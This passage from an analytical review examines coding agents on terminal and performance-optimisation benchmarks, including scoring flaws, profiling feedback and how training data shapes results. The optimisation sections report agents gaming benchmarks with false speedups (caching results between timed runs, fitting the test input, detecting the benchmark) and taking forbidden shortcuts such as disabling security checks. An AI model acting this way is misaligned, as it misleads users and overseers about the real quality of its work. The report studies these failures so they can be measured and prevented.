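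Agents do better when an error message, a described symptom or a short list of suspects leaves few possible causes, and worse when they have to decide what to observe and for how long. Debugging itself therefore doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. But the tests differ in many other ways, and none compares the same faults with and without an error message. TerminalWorld's pass rate for debugging doesn't settle the question either, because it covers too few tasks and doesn't separate visible faults from hidden ones.

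Even a clear error message may not identify the cause of a failure. In another task from Xie and colleagues, an agent had to start a virtual machine that accepted connections on port 2222. The program reported that it could not set up the port. An earlier copy of the virtual machine was still using it. The model with standard training kept changing the processor, display and network settings and got the same error each time. The recovery-trained model checked which process was using the port, stopped it and started the machine.

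## Performance optimisation

Agents can usually change a program without breaking it, but many of their changes make it little or no faster. A slow program prints no error, so the agent has to find out which parts are slow. TerminalWorld's performance tasks only involve measuring speed, so the evidence on optimisation comes from other benchmarks.

### The optimisation loop

Suppose a program reads a file of sales records, adds up the total for each customer and prints a report, which takes 100 seconds. A programmer who wants to make it faster typically repeats six steps:

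1. **Measure.** Run the program several times on a typical input and record the times, since one run can be slow by chance.
2. **Profile.** Run it under a profiler, a tool that records how much time the program spends in each function.
3. **Find the bottleneck.** Suppose the profile shows 80 seconds in a function that searches a long list for each customer, and 5 seconds in printing.
4. **Change the code.** Replace the list with an index that finds a customer directly.
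5. **Confirm that the results are unchanged.** Run the tests and compare the new report with the old one.
6. **Measure again.** Use the same input and the same machine, and keep the change only if the program is faster.

The third step limits what the fourth can achieve. If a function takes a fraction *f* of the runtime and becomes *s* times faster, the whole program becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

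times faster, a rule known as Amdahl's law. Making the search five times faster cuts it from 80 seconds to 16 and the total from 100 to 36, so the program runs about 2.8 times faster. Making the printing ten times faster saves only 4.5 seconds, for an overall speedup of about 1.05. Even removing the printing altogether would give only about 1.05.

The programmer then has to profile again, because the proportions have changed. Printing took 5% of the original runtime but takes 14% of the new one, so it may now be worth improving.

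### Comparing agents with experts

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 tasks from ten open-source projects, including the Python libraries NumPy, for numerical work, and Pandas, for data tables. Each task is based on a change by an expert programmer that made the project faster. The agent gets the code from before that change and a slow script, and has to speed up the script without changing what the code does.

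An attempt succeeds if the code passes the correctness tests and reaches at least 95% of the expert's speedup. If the expert made the code four times faster, the agent has to make it at least 3.8 times faster, so doubling the speed counts as a failure. The main score, Opt@1, is the share of tasks solved in one attempt.

The prompt, which Epoch AI's *GSO* page reproduces, tells the agent to explore the project, write a script that times the example, edit the code, then rebuild and time it again. It doesn't mention a profiler, so the agent has to decide how to look for the bottleneck.

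In May 2025, the best model solved less than 5% of the tasks and GPT-4o solved none. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first to reach 25%, according to the winter 2025 update from GSO. In a more recent but undated table from the Stanford AIMS Lab, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 44.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.2%, a difference of only four tasks.

*SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit on 498 tasks from nine Python projects by dividing the agent's speedup by the expert's. An agent that makes the code 1.2 times faster when the expert made it five times faster scores 0.24, and an agent that beats the expert scores above 1. A patch that fails the correctness tests counts as no speedup, so it scores 1 divided by the expert's speedup.

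The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratios. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early model, scored 0.024. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score in the published results, 0.225, and in April 2026 it was still ahead of the newer Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.155. The harmonic mean makes it misleading to read these scores as meaning that agents achieve less than a quarter of an expert's speedup.

### How one task can dominate a score

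The harmonic mean is the number of tasks divided by the sum of 1/ratio. A task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the sum, and a task with the lowest allowed ratio, 0.001, adds 1,000. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and got 0.001 on the other would score 498/1,497, or 0.33.

*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, July 2026) examined eight submissions that appeared on both leaderboards, all using the OpenHands framework. On SWE-fficiency, the ten worst tasks accounted for 58.5% to 82.8% of each submission's sum. A single task accounted for a third of Claude Opus 4.5's sum.

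Chen and colleagues recalculated the scores with the lowest ratio set at 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2:

| Model on OpenHands, April 2026 | GSO | SWE-fficiency | SWE-fficiency, capped penalty | Median ratio to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% | 0.155 | 0.952 | 1.006 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.5% | 0.148 | 0.944 | 1.004 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% | 0.225 | 0.904 | 0.986 |
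| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.6% | 0.102 | 0.888 | 0.993 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.7% | 0.116 | 0.767 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 0.106 | 0.818 | 0.919 |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 0.157 | 0.867 | 0.950 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.9% | 0.031 | 0.613 | 0.497 |

The cap changed the rank of six of the eight submissions. It also greatly changes how good agents appear, because the best ones matched the expert on a typical SWE-fficiency task but fell far behind on a few. The official score doesn't show how close agents usually come to an expert, though its heavy penalty for those failures may be reasonable, since a patch that breaks a program is worse than no patch.

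The official GSO and SWE-fficiency rankings disagreed on the order of 9 of the 28 possible pairs of submissions. GPT-5, for example, was seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency. The scoring rules explain part of the disagreement. When Chen and colleagues applied a pass-or-fail rule like GSO's to the SWE-fficiency results, the number of disagreements fell to 6.

GSO measures speed on hidden tests with new inputs, while SWE-fficiency measures it on the same script that the agent has been trying to speed up. An agent can therefore do well on SWE-fficiency with a change that helps only that script.

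### Replaying the experts' patches

A benchmark of this kind also needs expert patches that are reliably faster. Chen and colleagues ran the patches from GSO, SWE-fficiency and a third benchmark, SWE-Perf, on four types of Google Cloud machine, three times each, and checked whether each patch still met its benchmark's rule for selecting tasks. GSO generally requires a speedup of at least 1.2 times on each selected test. SWE-fficiency requires a gain of more than twice the normal measurement variation, and SWE-Perf requires a statistically supported gain of more than 5%.

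| Benchmark | Tasks | Expert patch faster in all 12 replays | Validity rule met in all 12 replays | Median change in runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% |

SWE-Perf has the most serious problem because it measures speed with the projects' ordinary unit tests, which often barely run the code that the expert improved. If the expert's patch makes no measurable difference, comparing an agent's patch with it mostly measures noise.

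The low count for GSO is less worrying than it looks, because a patch that makes the program much faster overall still fails the check if one test falls below the threshold in one of the 12 replays. But an agent close to the 95% threshold could pass on one machine and fail on another, so small differences between GSO scores mean little.

The large rise in GSO scores still stands after the audit. Scores rose from under 5% to 44.1%, or about 40 more tasks solved, and unstable measurements are unlikely to produce such a large and steady rise. A more serious doubt is whether newer models saw the experts' solutions in training, since all the projects are public. Shetty and colleagues argued in 2025 that this was not a risk because scores were so low, but that argument no longer holds now that scores have risen.

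The audit also supports the claim that agents can find useful optimisations. Chen and colleagues looked at ten public submissions on the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that passed every replay. At least one submission beat the original code on 449 tasks and matched or beat the expert on 384. Taking the best of ten submissions overstates what any one agent can do, but the results show that few of these tasks are beyond current models.

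### Speedups that are not real

An agent can also raise its score without making the program faster for its users. Suppose a test runs a 10-second calculation ten times and reports the average time. If the agent's version stores the first result and returns it the other nine times, the average falls to about one second, but a user who runs the calculation once still waits 10 seconds.

Other false speedups work only for the exact test input, or come from removing a feature that takes time. Ma and colleagues also found agents trying to detect whether the benchmark was running the code.

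Shetty and Jain (2025) measured how often models produced false speedups on GSO. They had GPT-5 judge each patch several times, using the expert's patch, the tests and a list of criteria, and took the majority verdict. On average, 30% of a model's attempts were false speedups, and 18% were false speedups that also passed the correctness tests. For OpenAI's o3, the second figure reached 30%. Shetty and Jain checked hundreds of the flagged patches by hand while developing the method, but the rates still depend on a language model's judgement.

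The effect on the main GSO score is usually smaller, because few of these tricks reach 95% of the expert's speedup, but it can be large for a weak model. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing false speedups lowered GPT-5.1's score on OpenHands from 20.6% to 19.6% and Kimi K2's from 9.8% to 3.9%. The GSO leaderboard now has a separate column for adjusted scores.

Better runtime measurement can prevent many false speedups. Deng and colleagues gave an agent repeated feedback on its average runtime for 100 SWE-fficiency tasks. It appeared to reach the expert's level on 62, but 18 of these speedups were false, mostly because the agent had stored results between runs. When the researchers timed only the first run, false speedups fell to three.

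Storing results can also be a good optimisation if real users repeat the same calculation. Whether a speedup is false therefore depends on how people will use the program, which the benchmark's instructions need to specify.

### Correct changes with no gain

The GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks give the agent a short script to speed up. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, October 2026) tests agents on something closer to a large website. Its 65 tasks are based on seven applications, each made up of several services that communicate over a network. The researchers added known design flaws that slowed the applications down, and scored agents by how much of the lost speed they recovered.

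Three models, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, were tested on three frameworks. The best combination, OpenHands with GLM-5.2, scored 42.0 out of 100. Of the 1,755 trials, 982 scored zero, and in 48.7% of these the agent had made a correct change that followed the rules but did not improve performance. The other zero scores came from broken programs, failed builds, timeouts and forbidden shortcuts such as turning off security checks.

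In one task, Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to speed up a media application with 13 services. It sensibly combined seven network calls into one, but it left in place a lock that allowed only one request at a time to read from the cache. The agent had examined these reads and judged them fast, which was true for a single user. With many users, requests had to wait for the lock, and this was the main cause of a 141-fold slowdown. The agent's version still took about six seconds to respond and scored zero.

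Zhang and colleagues conclude that finding the bottleneck is a central difficulty. The SWE-fficiency results also suggest this, since over 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the models never edited. This evidence is weaker, because an agent can sometimes get the same speedup by changing a different function.

Older models struggled with more than finding the bottleneck. Shetty and colleagues gave o4-mini written plans based on the experts' patches, including which files to change, but it still solved only 5.7% of GSO tasks in one attempt. Agents also stopped too early. When they fell short of the expert on SWE-fficiency, they had typically used at most about half of their 100 allowed actions.

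To see whether better measurements would help, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code with Qwen3.7-Max a tool that tested the application under load, profiled it and traced requests between services. The average score rose from 39.4 to 47.7. They ran the agent with the tool only once, but the three runs without it all scored between 37.9 and 40.2, so the gain is probably real.

On a hotel-booking task, the same agent scored 0, 0 and 75.3 without the tool. In the failed runs, it read the code and blamed the number of network calls. With the tool, it found that requests using a shared database took 22.2 seconds, compared with 10.8 milliseconds on another path. It fixed both problems and scored 88.8. However, scores fell with the tool on two of the seven applications.

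### Profilers that miss native code

An agent can miss the bottleneck even when it uses a profiler. Users call NumPy from Python, but much of its work runs in native code compiled from a language such as C. Python's built-in profiler, `cProfile`, can show that a call into NumPy is slow, but not which C function inside it takes the time.

Deng and colleagues used a different profiler, `py-spy`, which interrupts the program 100 times per second and records which functions are active, including native ones. If a function is active in 80 of 100 samples, it accounts for roughly 80% of the runtime. Their system, PerfAgent, summarises these results for the agent. After each attempt, it rebuilds the project, runs the relevant tests, profiles the new version and prompts the agent to try again, up to five times in total. It keeps the fastest correct version.

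One GSO task was to speed up a NumPy function that replaces text in an array. About 80% of the runtime went into creating a separate object for each element, deep in the C code. GPT-5.1 first added two shortcuts, which made the function 1.40 and then 2.36 times faster. The profile still showed time spent creating objects, so the agent wrote a new C function for the whole operation, which raised the speedup to 5.56 times. Its fourth version reached 5.87 times and its fifth was slightly slower, so PerfAgent kept the fourth. The ordinary OpenHands agent stopped after its first shortcut.

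Deng and colleagues also tested parts of the system separately. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 reached 95% of the expert's speedup, without counting false speedups:

| Setup with GPT-5.1 | GSO | SWE-fficiency, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 19.6% | 26% |
| Profiling instructions in the prompt | 16.7% | 44% |
| Repeated attempts with timing | 29.4% | 46% |
| Repeated attempts with timing and tests | 20.6% | 46% |
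| Repeated attempts with timing and profiles | 34.4% | 57% |
| PerfAgent, with all three kinds of feedback | 39.2% | 74% |

Repeated attempts with timing account for half of PerfAgent's gain on GSO. Adding profiles raised the score by five points when the agent had no test feedback and by almost 19 points when it did. The five-point increase represents about five tasks and could be due to chance, but profiles also helped on SWE-fficiency.

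Profiling instructions in the prompt didn't help on GSO, so the agent seems to benefit from getting a short summary at the right moment, not just from knowing that profilers exist. Most of `py-spy`'s lengthy output is irrelevant to the bottleneck.

PerfAgent's relative improvement over OpenHands was largest on GSO tasks where the expert had changed native code. Its success rate on these tasks was 31.7%, compared with 11.7% for OpenHands. On tasks where the expert had changed only Python, the rates were 50.0% and 31.0%. Native code remained harder even with a suitable profiler, perhaps because a mistake in C can crash the whole program.

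### Different workloads and frameworks

An agent that is good at speeding up one kind of program may do badly on another. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven combinations of model and framework on 12 programs, including a text processor and a climate model. No combination was best on more than four programs. OpenCode with GLM-5.1 had the highest average speedup, 9.9 times, but was not the best on any program. It had valid results for only ten of the 12, so its average isn't fully comparable with the others.

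The framework made a large difference on some programs. Claude Opus 4.7 made the text processor 23.5 times faster with OpenCode but only 1.04 times faster with Claude Code. For an image-processing program, the speedups were 4.3 with OpenCode and 10.7 with Claude Code. Across all 12 programs, OpenCode had the higher average speedup, 7.4 compared with 6.7. Without the text processor, Claude Code would have the higher average, about 7.9 compared with 6.7.

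These differences may also be partly due to chance, because each combination ran only once per program. In the main test, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 made one of the data-processing programs 23.2 times faster. In a small follow-up on the same program, its first sessions made it only 1.65 and 2.39 times faster. The follow-up had a limited budget, so conditions may have differed, but such a large gap makes any single result hard to trust.

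### What newer agents can do

Newer agents find worthwhile speedups much more often. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for 16 agents on 32 programs, most of them scientific applications from supercomputing competitions. Each agent had eight hours per program. An agent's score is the average share of the runtime it saved. A program that runs twice as fast earns 50%, and one that is incorrect or no faster earns nothing.

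Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.4%, both on Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra scored 47.2% on Codex. The lowest score was 25.5%. Anthropic's safety filters stopped three of Opus 5.5's runs, which counted as failures.

Most submitted programs were correct, with 472 of the 512 passing the checks. The two leading agents produced 60 of the correct programs, and 59 of these were at least 1.25 times faster than the original. The other 14 agents produced 412, and 125 of these did not reach that speedup. Correct programs with little speedup are therefore still common, but the strongest agents now mostly avoid them on this type of program.

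Liu and colleagues also analysed 480 runs of five weaker agents on an earlier version of the benchmark. The agents produced a correct program at least 1.25 times faster in 11.5% of runs without any timing, 37.1% of runs with timing only and 44.6% of runs with profiling. Model and task differences could explain some of this gap, because better models measure more often and some tasks make measuring easier. After adjustment for both, runs with timing cut runtime by only 4.4 percentage points more than runs without it, and the difference could be due to chance. PerfAgent's results are better evidence that profiling helps, because Deng and colleagues kept the model and tasks the same and changed only the feedback.

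Optimisation is also difficult because the value of one change can depend on another. In a program that simulates quantum circuits, an agent delayed loading large libraries until the program needed them. On its own, this made the program only 1.01 times faster, because almost every calculation still used the libraries. Another change sent more calculations to a simulator that didn't need the libraries. With that change in place, delayed loading made the program about 6.4 times faster. An agent that tested delayed loading first and discarded it would have lost most of the possible gain.

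Build and runtime settings also affect speed. Liu and colleagues ran one version of GROMACS, a program that simulates molecules, under four settings without changing its source code. Its speed ranged from 0.29 to 2.12 times the original. It reached the highest speed with one set of processor instructions on four threads, but with the same instructions on one thread it was slower than the original. Agents tuned the compiler or build in only 40 of the 476 submissions that the researchers classified, although agents do well at building software in other tests.

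An agent can optimise code that the program never runs. In HPL, a program that solves large systems of equations, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrote `HPL_dgemm.c`, which multiplies matrices. It then compared the new compiled program with the old one and found that they were identical, because HPL was calling a different function, `cblas_dgemm`. The agent moved its optimisation to that function.

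## Plan length, feedback and choice of tool as explanations

Longer tasks are harder for agents, but length can't explain why they do better at building than at scripting, because building takes more commands. Feedback is a more promising explanation. In several experiments, agents did much better when the output showed whether their work met the goal. It is less clear how many tasks agents fail because they choose the wrong tool.

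### Longer plans

Chu and colleagues grouped the TerminalWorld tasks by the number of commands in the reference solution and by how long a person took to complete them. Tasks with 6 to 10 commands had pass rates of up to 70.6%. Those with 21 or more had pass rates of 25.0% to 41.2%, and the lowest rate was for those that people had finished in under a minute. The time a person takes is a poor guide to how hard a task is for an agent, because a program may take an hour to compile but need only one command.

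Tasks with few commands are not always easy. Those with one to five commands had a pass rate of only 51.0% when the recording was longer than three minutes. The 70.6% is the best result among several groups, and some of these groups contain few tasks because the 200 tasks are divided by both number of commands and recording time.

Another benchmark, ToolBench-X, shows a smaller effect. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,106 tasks with deliberately unreliable tools. The tools were Python functions, not shell commands. The models' average accuracy was 42.1% on tasks with up to three tools, 39.3% with four and 34.3% with five or more. All 12 models did worse on tasks with five or more tools than on tasks with up to three.

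Chu and colleagues conclude that the length of the plan is the main source of difficulty. This may be true within a domain, but it doesn't fit the differences between domains:

| Domain in TerminalWorld | Average commands in the reference solution | Average pass rate | Implied rate of unfixed errors per command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment setup | 8.8 | 87.5% | 1.5% |
| Software build and test | 16.7 | 78.1% | 1.5% |
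| Scripting and automation | 13.3 | 39.1% | 6.8% |

The last column gives the error rate per command that would produce each pass rate if every command were equally likely to go wrong and any unfixed error made the task fail. The rate is the same for setup and building, so length alone could explain the small gap between their pass rates. The rate for scripting is about 4.6 times as high. These estimates are rough because the pass rates for building and scripting have standard errors of up to about nine points. Chu and colleagues don't give separate average lengths for debugging and performance tasks, so those can't be compared in this way.

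### A simple model of errors and corrections

An agent can complete a long task despite making many mistakes if it notices and fixes most of them. Suppose it gets a step wrong with probability *e*, and notices and fixes a share *c* of its errors. Its chance of completing a task with *n* steps is then

(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

A longer task can be easier than a shorter one if the agent's errors are easier to find. Suppose that every step succeeds 95% of the time. If the agent never notices an error in a 13-step script, it completes the script 51% of the time. If it notices and fixes four in five errors in a 17-step build, only 1% of steps leave a lasting error, and it completes the build 84% of the time.

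The assumed 95% is not far from the success rates of real tool calls. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, a 2026 study of agents for office work, 90.7% to 93.3% of calls reported success when agents had ordinary tools, with or without Bash. These rates don't measure *e* directly, because they count harmless errors, such as a search that finds nothing, as failures and count commands that ran without error but did the wrong thing as successes.

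The model makes several other simplifications. Like the earlier formula without corrections, it treats errors as independent. It assumes that fixing an error takes no time and causes no new problems. It also takes the number of steps to be the number of commands in the reference solution, though agents typically issue more.

Pass rates alone can't show whether agents make fewer errors when building or just fix more of them. An agent that gets 7.5% of its build commands wrong and fixes four in five has the same pass rate as one that gets 1.5% wrong and fixes none. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to review runs from each domain and record every wrong step, whether the output revealed it, and whether the agent fixed it. They could also introduce the same fault with and without an error message.

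### Noticing an error and fixing it

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) introduced faults into 24 multi-step tasks and tested six models on them. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout or a missing tool, while others made the tool return a plausible but wrong value. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the call had worked.

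After a correction for these false alarms, agents missed roughly 12% of explicit errors and 56% of wrong values. The second rate is 4.7 times the first, which is about the ratio of the unfixed error rate in scripting to that in building. Feedback could therefore explain the whole gap, but only if every building mistake caused an explicit error, every scripting mistake was silent, and agents fixed everything they noticed.

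Real work is more mixed. In QuoteBench, for example, only about a third of failed shell commands returned an exit code of zero. Feedback probably explains part of the gap, and agents may also make more mistakes when scripting.

Noticing an error doesn't guarantee that the agent will fix it. For a given type of fault, agents that noticed it were more likely to recover, but the link weakened after Kraishan accounted for differences between models, and the remaining link could be due to chance. The measure of recovery was also noisy, because a run counted as recovered if it ended in the same state as a run without faults, and even two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time.

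Small models can become more likely to repeat a command after seeing it fail. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When the models chose among four possible actions, the probability of choosing the one that had failed rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Most of the effect came from having the text of the failed call in the prompt, regardless of the reported result. Replacing that text with a description of the error removed 76% of the effect.

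Leading models are far larger and may not behave this way. In Kraishan's tests, agents made the same call with the same arguments three or more times in a row in less than 2% of runs with a fault.

### Taking feedback away

A direct way to test the feedback explanation is to give an agent the same tasks with and without feedback. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 300 tasks of writing a checker, a program that searches source code for a particular kind of security flaw. The checker has to report the flaw in an old version of a project but not in the fixed version. The agent was DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the OpenCode framework.

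| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in CheckerBench | Checker compiles | Checker tells the two versions apart | Passes all requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full setup | 92.67% | 90.67% | 39.67% |
| Results of compiling and running hidden | 67.33% | 41.67% | 13.33% |
| No guides or strategy references | 79.33% | 52.67% | 8.33% |

Hiding the results cut the pass rate by two-thirds. The share of checkers that could tell the versions apart fell by 49 percentage points, about twice the drop in the share that compiled. He et al. warn that the full setup was run earlier under different conditions, so the missing feedback may not account for the entire drop.

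Feedback made almost no difference in a similar experiment on bug fixing. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 Python bugs from SWE-bench. In one condition, the agents could run the code freely. In another, the prompt prohibited running tests or project scripts, and the software the projects needed was missing. For Claude Code and Codex, the average success rate differed by 1.25 percentage points between these conditions, which could easily be due to chance.

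The agents found the right files over 95% of the time without running anything, and they often needed only one edit. When they did run tests, the results could be misleading, since between 81% and 100% of the failed fixes had passed the agent's own tests. The models may also have seen some of these well-known bugs in training. To address this, the researchers repeated the experiment with an older model, but it fixed only 10% of the bugs in either condition, too few to show much about the effect of feedback.

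The two experiments are compatible if feedback helps mainly when it tests what the task requires. In CheckerBench, the agent could run its checker on both versions of the code to see whether it caught the flaw. In the bug-fixing experiment, the agent had to choose its own tests, and these often missed what was still wrong.

Two other studies fit this account. In *PROBE* (2026), a test of code generation, feedback reduced compilation errors by about four percentage points on average but had less effect on crashes, timeouts and wrong output. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) reports that extra tools did little to help agents design computer chips, because the tools could confirm that a design compiled but not that it worked.

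This may be why agents do well at building, where a compiler's errors are closely related to the goal, and worse at scripting and optimisation, where a program can run without error and still not achieve the goal. The gains from profiling with PerfAgent also support this explanation.

### Hints and second chances

Agents often fail because they don't know what went wrong. On 200 ToolBench-X tasks, Tian and colleagues gave five models a second chance after each failure. A short hint describing the fault raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 points, while ten extra rounds without a hint raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5 points. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 84.0% with the hint and 52.0% with extra rounds alone.

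The hint recovered roughly 60% to 80% of the accuracy that the models had lost to unreliable tools. The researchers could describe the faults exactly because they had created them, but an agent on a real computer rarely gets such a precise explanation. The experiment shows that the models could often act on a correct diagnosis, but it doesn't show that ordinary error messages would help as much.

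General advice can make an agent do worse. Gupta (2026), in *AgentFaultBench*, gave agents tasks on GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, and introduced faults such as temporarily refused requests. When an agent tried to stop too early, it received either advice on how to recover or a neutral message inviting it to take another turn. Compared with the neutral message, advice changed the success rate by −8.33 points for GPT-4o mini, 0.00 for GPT-4.1 mini and +1.06 for GPT-4.1. Some runs of the two GPT-4.1 models were interrupted, so their results are inconclusive.

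The advice included an instruction to report the task as incomplete if a required step remained blocked. In all 20 cases where GPT-4o mini succeeded with the neutral message but failed with advice, it had been told to slow down its requests. The restriction lasted only one or five seconds, but the agent made no more calls and reported that it could not finish. The instruction to report the task as incomplete may have caused this, though Gupta didn't isolate its effect from the rest of the message.

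A later version gave agents a record of which operations had actually run, along with advice on the next step. On six related tasks, they reached the correct final state in 161 of 192 planned runs, compared with 142 when the feedback was neutral. The record may have helped because it contained information the agents lacked, but the experiment didn't test the record separately from the advice.

Background information about a project is less useful when a lack of information isn't what makes the agent fail. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared ways of supplying such information to two agents on 17 programming tasks. None measurably changed the number of correct solutions, although the test was too small to rule out a modest effect. The study attributes the failures to a lack of programming skill rather than missing facts about the project.

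### Choice of tool

Agents sometimes ignore a program that would make a task much easier. One TerminalWorld task required a file in DjVu, a format for scanned documents. The container had two utilities for the job, `cjb2` and `djvumake`, but the agent never tried them and spent 56 turns building the file's binary structure by hand.

In 55.3% of failed runs, the agent never used a specialised tool that appeared in the reference solution. Chu and colleagues take this as evidence that TerminalWorld tests whether agents can find and use unfamiliar tools. However, they don't report the same figure for successful runs. If agents also skipped the specialised tool in about half of those, skipping it would do little to explain the failures.

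Successful agents seem to use different commands from people. Chu and colleagues found that, of the distinct commands used in either a successful run or its reference solution, a median of only 21.4% appeared in both. In one task, which required extracting login details from a recording of network traffic, the reference solution used `ettercap`, while agents succeeded with `tshark` and Python.

Low overlap doesn't always mean that an agent used a different method. Suppose a reference solution has eight distinct commands, and the agent uses five of them plus 15 others, such as `ls` and `cat`, to inspect files and directories. The overlap is 5 out of 23, or about 22%, even though the agent used most of the reference commands. The overlap measure therefore can't show how often agents succeeded without the specialised tool.

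Choosing another tool can also lead to a near miss, and near misses make up 66.4% of failed runs. If this figure and the 55.3% cover the same runs, at least 21.7% of failures are in both groups. In these runs, the agent had a reasonable approach without the specialised tool, so the choice of tool may not have caused the failure.

Agents may find specialised tools more easily when the tools are clearly documented. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents working on genomics tasks could find the right specialist AI model among four in their container. Each model had its own directory and instructions, so the models were probably easier to notice than two utilities among hundreds of installed programs.

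Agents may also need to know how to use a specialised tool well, not just that it exists. In CheckerBench, removing the guides and strategy references, which included documentation and example checkers, cut the pass rate from 39.67% to 8.33%, although the agent still had the analysis software. The warning about different run conditions applies here too.

A better test for TerminalWorld would be to repeat the failed tasks with the specialised tool named in the prompt. Researchers would also need to repeat them without naming the tool, because any second attempt might succeed by luck. If naming the tool helped much more in scripting than in building, tool choice could explain part of the gap between the two domains.

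### Why failed runs cost more

Agents often spend a lot of time on tasks they fail. In TerminalWorld, failed runs used an average of 3.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as successful ones and took 1.4 times as long. Failed runs made up 43% of attempts but 63% of the total cost. GPT-5.5 averaged 7.9 turns and 76,000 tokens when it succeeded, compared with 24.1 turns and about 1.07 million tokens when it failed.

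Chu and colleagues suggest that agents keep exploring because they lack reliable plans and rules for when to stop. Harder tasks would also take more turns whether or not the agent succeeded, so not all of the extra turns are wasted. But extra rounds brought only small gains in ToolBench-X, which suggests that continuing is often not enough.

The framework also affects how long failed runs last. Claude Opus 4.7's failed runs on Terminus-2 averaged 25.0 turns, compared with 12.0 for its successful runs. On Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, the same model took slightly fewer turns when it failed than when it succeeded. A different framework may therefore shorten long, unproductive searches without making the agent more likely to succeed.

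## Training data and practice environments as explanations

Training strongly affects which command-line tasks an agent can do, but it may not explain the gap between building and scripting. Practice tasks for bug fixing are almost ready-made, while tasks for diagnosis and performance work need running systems and reliable measurements. But practice in one domain often helps in others, so an agent isn't necessarily weak in a domain it has rarely practised.

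### Imitation and reinforcement learning

A language model first learns to predict a large amount of text, including manuals, source code and forum answers. Developers then train it to work as an agent, usually starting with imitation (supervised fine-tuning). A stronger model, the teacher, attempts a set of practice tasks, and the developers record each command and its output. The student model then learns to predict what the teacher wrote at each step. This is fairly simple, because the student doesn't run any commands and the tasks don't need verifiers. But the student never sees the results of its own choices.

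In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in real containers and a verifier scores the results. With GRPO, a common method, the model makes several attempts at each task, and training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, no score differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the task.

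If the model succeeds with probability *p* and makes *k* independent attempts, the chance that a task produces both successes and failures is

1 − *p*ᵏ − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt, eight attempts have a 99% chance of including both a success and a failure. That chance falls to 15% if the agent's success rate is 2% or 98%. Training that compares attempts at the same task therefore gives the agent little to learn from in a domain where it almost always fails, which could preserve an early gap between domains.

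### Where practice tasks come from

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-Universe*, describe three common ways to make practice tasks:

- **Past bug fixes.** Developers restore a project to its state just before a fix. The original bug report becomes the instruction, and the tests that came with the fix become the verifier.
- **Injected bugs.** Developers break a working project so that some of its tests fail. A few projects can yield many tasks this way, but every task is a repair.
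- **Generated tasks.** A language model writes the task and its environment from scratch. This works for any domain, but the results tend to be smaller and tidier than real projects.

Most other terminal work has no equivalent of a bug report with a tested fix. *SETA* (Shen, Huang et al., 2026) points out that developers have to create the instruction, environment and verifier together. This often goes wrong. In *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin et al., 2026), a language model reviewed the tasks generated for the paper, judged that 76.4% had verifiers too weak to enforce a correct solution, and then repaired the tasks. Without such repairs, reinforcement learning can reward an agent for incomplete work.

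Diagnosis requires a running system and enough time for the fault to appear, which is 5 to 15 minutes in DevOps-Gym's monitoring tasks. A standard training run in Tmax has 500 steps, each with 32 attempts at each of 8 tasks, or 128,000 attempts. If every attempt involved watching a server for 10 minutes, the run would need more than 21,000 hours of container time.

Performance tasks need stable timings. If timings vary as much as they did in the replays of expert patches, training will sometimes reward a useless change.

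The published datasets are correspondingly uneven. Ivison and colleagues used a language model to sort tasks from their own dataset and six earlier ones into nine domains. In the earlier datasets, the largest domain made up 34% to 95% of the tasks. The highest share was for software engineering in SWE-Smith, a set of injected bugs.

This pattern fits the contrast between agents' high scores on well-known bug-fixing tests and their poor results in monitoring. But it is only a correlation, and it doesn't fit the main gap in TerminalWorld very well, because practice tasks are plentiful for fixing bugs but not for building software. Laboratories may have many more build tasks than the public datasets suggest, since any public project can serve as one and the compiler partly checks the result.

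### Nemotron-Terminal

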